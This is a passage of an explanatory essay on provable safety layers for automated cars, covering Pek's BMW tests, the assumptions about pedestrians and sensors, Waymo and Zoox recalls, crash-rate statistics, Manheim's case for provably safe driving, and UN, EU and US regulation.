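In August 2018, Pek ran 127 tests on a fenced site near Munich with a BMW 7 Series, at up to 54 km/h and in weather from heavy rain to sunshine. The stationary obstacles were foam cars and foam pedestrians, which the BMW detected with its own sensors. A computer simulated all moving traffic.

For some tests, Pek wrote a deliberately dangerous planner that aimed for random speeds and weaved from side to side. In one run, the planner accelerated the BMW to about 10 m/s toward a foam car. The layer let the BMW continue until the last moment it could still stop safely, then braked it to a standstill just in front of the foam car. In another run, at 13 m/s, the BMW swerved into the next lane.

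The layer also selected between maneuvers when a simulated car cut in and braked hard. The BMW braked when the initial distance was 54 m, and swerved onto the shoulder when the distance was 45 m and shoulder use was allowed.

In the pedestrian tests, the BMW swerved around a foam figure at about 12 m/s, with a sideways acceleration of up to 4.8 m/s². Pek had timed the simulated step into the road to force the swerve. These runs show that a real car can carry out the layer's emergency maneuvers, even close to its physical limits, but not how often it would notice a real pedestrian in time.

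### When another driver breaks the rules

If an oncoming driver suddenly crosses into the ego vehicle's lane, the proof no longer applies. Once the safety layer widens its prediction of what that driver might do, there may be no safe plan left. The ego vehicle can still follow its last verified fallback, which is usually to brake.

Suppose both cars are driving at 50 km/h and are 30 m apart when the other driver crosses the line. If neither brakes, they collide at a closing speed of 100 km/h. If the ego vehicle immediately brakes at 8 m/s², the cars meet after 1.3 s at a closing speed of about 61 km/h. The fallback makes the crash much less severe but can't prevent it. Swerving might prevent it if the next lane or the shoulder is free.

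Under legal safety, the driver who broke the rule is to blame for such a crash. Pek expects this to reduce liability claims against automated vehicles, since a collision would happen only if someone else broke a rule. But drivers also have a legal duty to allow for other people's mistakes. Germany's road traffic regulations, for example, require drivers to slow down and be ready to brake around children. A car that assumes children never run into the road could satisfy its formal rules and still violate this duty.

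### Hidden road users

A safety layer can account for people it can't see by assuming they are there. In his recordings from Munich, Pek placed phantom obstacles at the edges of the car's view, 150 m ahead and 100 m to each side. On an open road, these obstacles hardly slow the car, because it needs only about 16 m to stop from 50 km/h. On a street lined with parked cars, the view to the side may end a meter from the car's path, so a phantom obstacle would be that close.

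How slowly the car then has to drive depends on the time T between the moment a person becomes visible and the moment that person reaches the car's path. If the car drives on at speed v, its front passes every point up to vT ahead before the person gets there. If it brakes, it stops after δv + v²/2a, where δ is again the reaction time. It could hit anyone who steps out between these two distances. To be safe everywhere, the car must therefore be able to stop within vT:

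$$\delta v+\frac{v^2}{2a}\le vT\quad\Longrightarrow\quad v\le 2a\,(T-\delta).$$

With braking at 8 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.3 s, the limits are:

| Time until the person reaches the car's path | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 40 km/h |
| 0.7 s | 23 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 12 km/h |
| 0.3 s | 0 km/h |

A safety layer that allowed for a child running out from behind every parked car would make the ego vehicle crawl down many residential streets. The vehicle can drive at a normal speed if the layer assumes that nobody steps out illegally, but then the guarantee doesn't cover the child.

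On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* summarizes the investigators' account. The girl got out of a car in a line of waiting traffic and hurried across the street in front of that car and behind a large SUV. The taxi was driving at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet beyond a 15 mph school zone. The girl reported minor injuries.

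Waymo said the car braked to under 6 mph before it hit her, according to KFI AM 640's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near School, NHTSA Launches Investigation* (2026). These two speeds are enough to estimate how much slower the car would have had to drive. At a constant braking rate, the distance needed to slow from one speed to another is proportional to the difference between their squares. A car that began to brake at the same point and at the same rate would have stopped before reaching the girl if its speed in mph satisfied

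$$v^2\le 17^2-6^2=253,$$

which means about 15.9 mph or less. At the school zone's limit of 15 mph, the car would probably have stopped in time, though the margin is small and the reported speeds are approximate.

Waymo argued that even an attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph, a figure from the company's own model, EVMagz reported. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is investigating whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The police said the girl had crossed away from the crosswalk, so a simple formal rule could assign the fault to her without considering whether the car was cautious enough.

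### How far a pedestrian can get

A layer that includes pedestrians in its prediction needs limits on how they move. Pek and colleagues assume that a pedestrian can accelerate at no more than 0.6 m/s², compared with 8 m/s² for a vehicle. The table gives the radius of the circle of possible positions for a pedestrian under this limit, a pedestrian who can accelerate at 2 m/s², and a vehicle.

| Time | Pedestrian, 0.6 m/s² | Pedestrian, 2 m/s² | Vehicle, 8 m/s² |
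|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.3 m | 1 m | 4 m |
| 2 s | 1.2 m | 4 m | 16 m |
| 3 s | 2.7 m | 9 m | 36 m |

The small circles leave most of the road free, but an acceleration of 0.6 m/s² is too low for someone who breaks into a run. At this rate, a person standing 1 m from the car's path would need 1.8 s to reach it, and the formula for hidden road users would give a safe passing speed of up to 88 km/h. If the person can accelerate at 2 m/s², the time falls to 1 s and the safe speed to 40 km/h. A safety layer with a correct proof could therefore allow a fatal plan if the assumed acceleration is too low.

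Pek's dissertation also assumes a maximum speed for pedestrians. He takes it from ISO 13855, a standard for protecting workers around machines in factories, and notes that no suitable standard for road traffic exists yet. A running child may exceed this speed.

The prediction treats cyclists as a separate class with its own limits. It narrows their occupancy sets mainly through the lanes they may use, and this narrowing depends on the map showing those lanes. Pek points out that a cyclist at a junction may stop and dismount. They then move like a pedestrian, and the cyclist limits and rules no longer fit. The same problem arises if the sensors mistake a cyclist for a pedestrian or vice versa.

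### Wrong measurements, maps and signals

Pek writes that his framework can compensate for poor data ("garbage in, safety out"). This is true for errors within the stated uncertainty. But if the sensors miss a person entirely, the safety layer computes no occupancy set for that person and may approve a plan that hits them.

Even the stated uncertainty can be too small. In the BMW, the program that tracked other road users estimated a standard deviation for each measured quantity, and Pek used it as the width of the error interval. If an error follows a normal distribution, an interval of one standard deviation each way contains the true value only 68% of the time. For two independent quantities, such as position and speed, both intervals are correct 46% of the time, but the proof requires them to be correct every time. Wider intervals would be correct more often, but no finite interval covers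 every possible error of a normal distribution.

The 101 failed checks mentioned earlier came from a 21-minute drive with a human at the wheel. Their causes show how data and missing rules affect the layer:

| Reason for the failed check | Number | Pek's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | justified |
| Very uncertain measurements | 18 | justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the lane | 3 | justified |
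| Right of way missing from the prediction | 33 | unjustified |
| Solver failure | 14 | unjustified |
| Vehicle leaving the mapped area | 7 | unjustified |

The seven failures in the last row came from one car that turned into a parking area missing from the map. The layer could no longer restrict that car to any lane, so the car's occupancy set grew until it covered the BMW's own position. This gap in the map made the layer too cautious, but if a map shows a closed lane as open, the layer approves plans that lead into it.

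Traffic lights involve a similar trade-off. If the prediction ignores them, it allows for cross traffic even when those drivers have a red light, and the ego vehicle waits unnecessarily. Including the lights in the prediction avoids this wait, but if the camera mistakes red for green, the prediction leaves out cars that are about to cross.

### Recalls of driverless taxis

Driverless taxis in American cities show which of these assumptions fail on real streets, and how often. The recall reports from Waymo and Zoox don't mention a set-based safety layer, so these failures can't show how well one would have worked.

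**Predicting other drivers.** In Las Vegas on April 8, 2025, an empty Zoox taxi collided with a car that had slowly approached from the side. Nobody was hurt. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the taxi slowed and steered right because its software predicted that the car would continue, but the car stopped to let it pass. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox blames an "inaccurately confident prediction" that could occur at speeds above 40 mph. Zoox updated the software in all 270 vehicles. Set-based prediction addresses this type of error, since the occupancy set would have covered both the car stopping and the car continuing.

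**Detecting people.** A month later, an e-scooter rider ran into a stopped Zoox taxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The taxi then started to move but didn't touch the rider. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that the software could lose track of a person lying right next to the car. In July 2026, Zoox issued another recall because its software might not detect heavy smoke (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*, 2026). Better planning would not have fixed either problem.

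The guarantee does not cover knowing which road is open. In April 2026, Waymo taxis in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones six times. On May 18, seven taxis near San Francisco drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says its software failed to recognize the construction zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The company updated all affected vehicles in June and returned to the freeways.

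The problem came back, and Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eleven more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 9, none with a collision or injury. California restricted Waymo's permit on November 11, and the company then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then recalled 4,488 vehicles. On the same day, it issued another recall because its cars did not always obey police officers' hand signals to stay stopped. It had no fix for this yet.

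The guarantee doesn't cover traffic rules that don't concern collisions, such as the American rule that drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. In September 2025, Waymo taxis began driving on too early after stopping for such buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to an update that changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The software sometimes determined that the taxi was in the bus's way and should move. No collision occurred, so a layer that only checks for collisions might have approved all of these maneuvers.

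Waymo finished updating the cars on November 17, 2025, but the incidents continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin in January 2026. A taxi stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the taxi drove past while children were boarding. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

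The guarantee doesn't cover whether the car knows what the road surface is like. In April 2026, a Waymo taxi detected deep water on a 40 mph road but only slowed down and drove in. As an interim measure, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive if flooding was likely, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). This failure resembles the friction problem discussed earlier, except that the car had noticed the hazard.

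### What crash rates can show

Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure that Rivers repeats alongside the recalls. The figure is compatible with the recalls because a taxi that passes a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't add to the crash rate, and neither did the incidents in closed lanes between October and November.

A percentage reduction is also hard to interpret without the number of crashes behind it. Suppose human drivers would have had 20 serious crashes over the same distance and the automated cars had one. That is a 95% reduction, but chance has a large effect on such small counts, so at 95% confidence we could conclude only that the true reduction is at least 76%. The comparison must also use similar roads, weather and times of day, since a company chooses where its taxis drive.

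Pek and colleagues cite an estimate that automated cars would have to drive 440 million km to show, with 95% confidence, that they are safer than people. The estimate agrees with the rule of three used earlier. If no fatal crash occurs in 440 million km, the true rate is probably below one in 147 million km, which is close to the rate for American drivers.

They add that every major software change would require such a test again. Waymo's school bus problem, for example, started with an update to cars that had already driven for years. Unlike a good driving record, which shows how safe a fleet was with its past software on its past routes, a proof can cover a new version before it drives, but only for the dangers that its model includes.

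### Are self-driving cars a model for provable safety?

David Manheim (2024), in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, responds to critics who doubt that formal proofs can be useful for AI systems in the physical world. He argues that self-driving cars are a practical counterexample, and proposes a guarantee with three parts:

- The car's basic software is a verified operating system kernel. Developers can already prove that such a kernel has no buffer overflows or deadlocks and always responds within a fixed time.
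- Verified code lets the neural network carry out only actions that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety permits. The network may be unreliable, since this code checks everything it does.
- Engineers measure how often the sensors fail and add redundancy, as they do for other hardware.

Together, these would give the car a proven upper limit on its risk of causing a crash. Manheim argues that a proof becomes feasible once people define precisely what responsible behavior means in a particular field. He doesn't claim that this would solve AI safety in general.

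Tests on model cars and on Pek's BMW support much of the proposal, but it is weakest where it depends on the sensors. Even with perfect software, the car could hit someone it failed to detect. It would again take hundreds of millions of hours of testing to show that such failures almost never happen, so the proposal only moves the testing problem from the planner to the sensors.

Manheim's answer is redundancy. If three independent sensors each miss a person once in 1,000 encounters, all three miss the same person only once in a billion. But failures often share a cause, such as smoke that blinds cameras and laser scanners together. If just 1% of each sensor's misses affect all three at once, all three miss about once in 100,000 encounters, or 10,000 times as often. He also points to research that applies formal methods to perception. These methods can prove properties of a network for specified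 inputs, but someone still has to specify everything a street can look like.

Another objection is that the definition of safety is too narrow. Manheim compares a safe automated car to a defensive driver, who counts as safe even though others may still crash into them. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands that a car avoid every accident. But defensive drivers also slow down near schools because they expect children to make mistakes, and a car that doesn't could still count as safe under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Designers can add stricter rules near schools if they know which rules are missing, though the car would then drive more slowly there.

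Manheim later edited his essay to add exceptions for pedestrians who jump out in front of the car, other illegal acts, and events such as lightning strikes. He had also written that the cars would only "have" accidents if their sensors were wrong, and he corrected "have" to "cause". These edits make the argument more accurate, but they also show how easy it is to overstate the guarantee when describing it briefly.

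He treats deliberate attacks like other violations. If someone hides a stop sign, a human driver who misses it isn't to blame, and the law can punish the attacker. This settles who is responsible but doesn't protect the passengers.

It is also uncertain how far the example extends beyond driving. Traffic law already defines what each driver should do and expect of others, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety turns part of it into formulas. Manheim suggests that existing law could play a similar role for AI systems that might help someone build a biological weapon, but acknowledges that other risks would first need new definitions of safety.

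### What regulators require

Regulators rely mainly on documented safety analyses, audits, tests and reports from the road to judge whether an automated car is safe. They do not require a mathematical proof.

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping on roads that separate opposing traffic and exclude pedestrians and cyclists. It therefore avoids most of the problems of city driving. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. For a car that cuts in, the regulation gives a formula. Subject to some further conditions, the system must avoid a crash if the time to collision at that moment is longer than

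$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\cdot 6\ \text{m/s}^2}+0.35\ \text{s},$$

where v_rel is the difference in speed. In the earlier highway example, the ego vehicle drives at 20 m/s and the other car cuts in at 13.5 m/s. The limit is 0.89 s, which corresponds to a gap of 5.8 m. The braking set requires 19.6 m in the same situation, because it allows for the other car braking as hard as it can, while the UN formula assumes that it keeps its speed.

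UN experts have also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving, including in cities. It would require a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Authorities would audit this argument and the manufacturer's safety management, test the vehicle on tracks and public roads, and monitor it after approval. A proof about the planner could be part of the evidence, but the manufacturer would still have to justify the proof's assumptions.

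The European Union already has rules for fully automated vehicles such as driverless taxis, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. They combine similar audits and tests, and include a suggested target of no more than one death in ten million hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing that a vehicle meets this target through driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or more than three years of nonstop driving by 1,000 cars.

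In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA steps in mainly when it finds a defect. Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA, which is how the investigation in Santa Monica began. States can add their own requirements, and California used its permit system to take Waymo off the freeways.

Pek sees certification as the main obstacle to using his layer in production cars. Lawmakers, manufacturers and transport companies would first have to agree on which traffic rules the car may expect others to follow and where it may safely stop.
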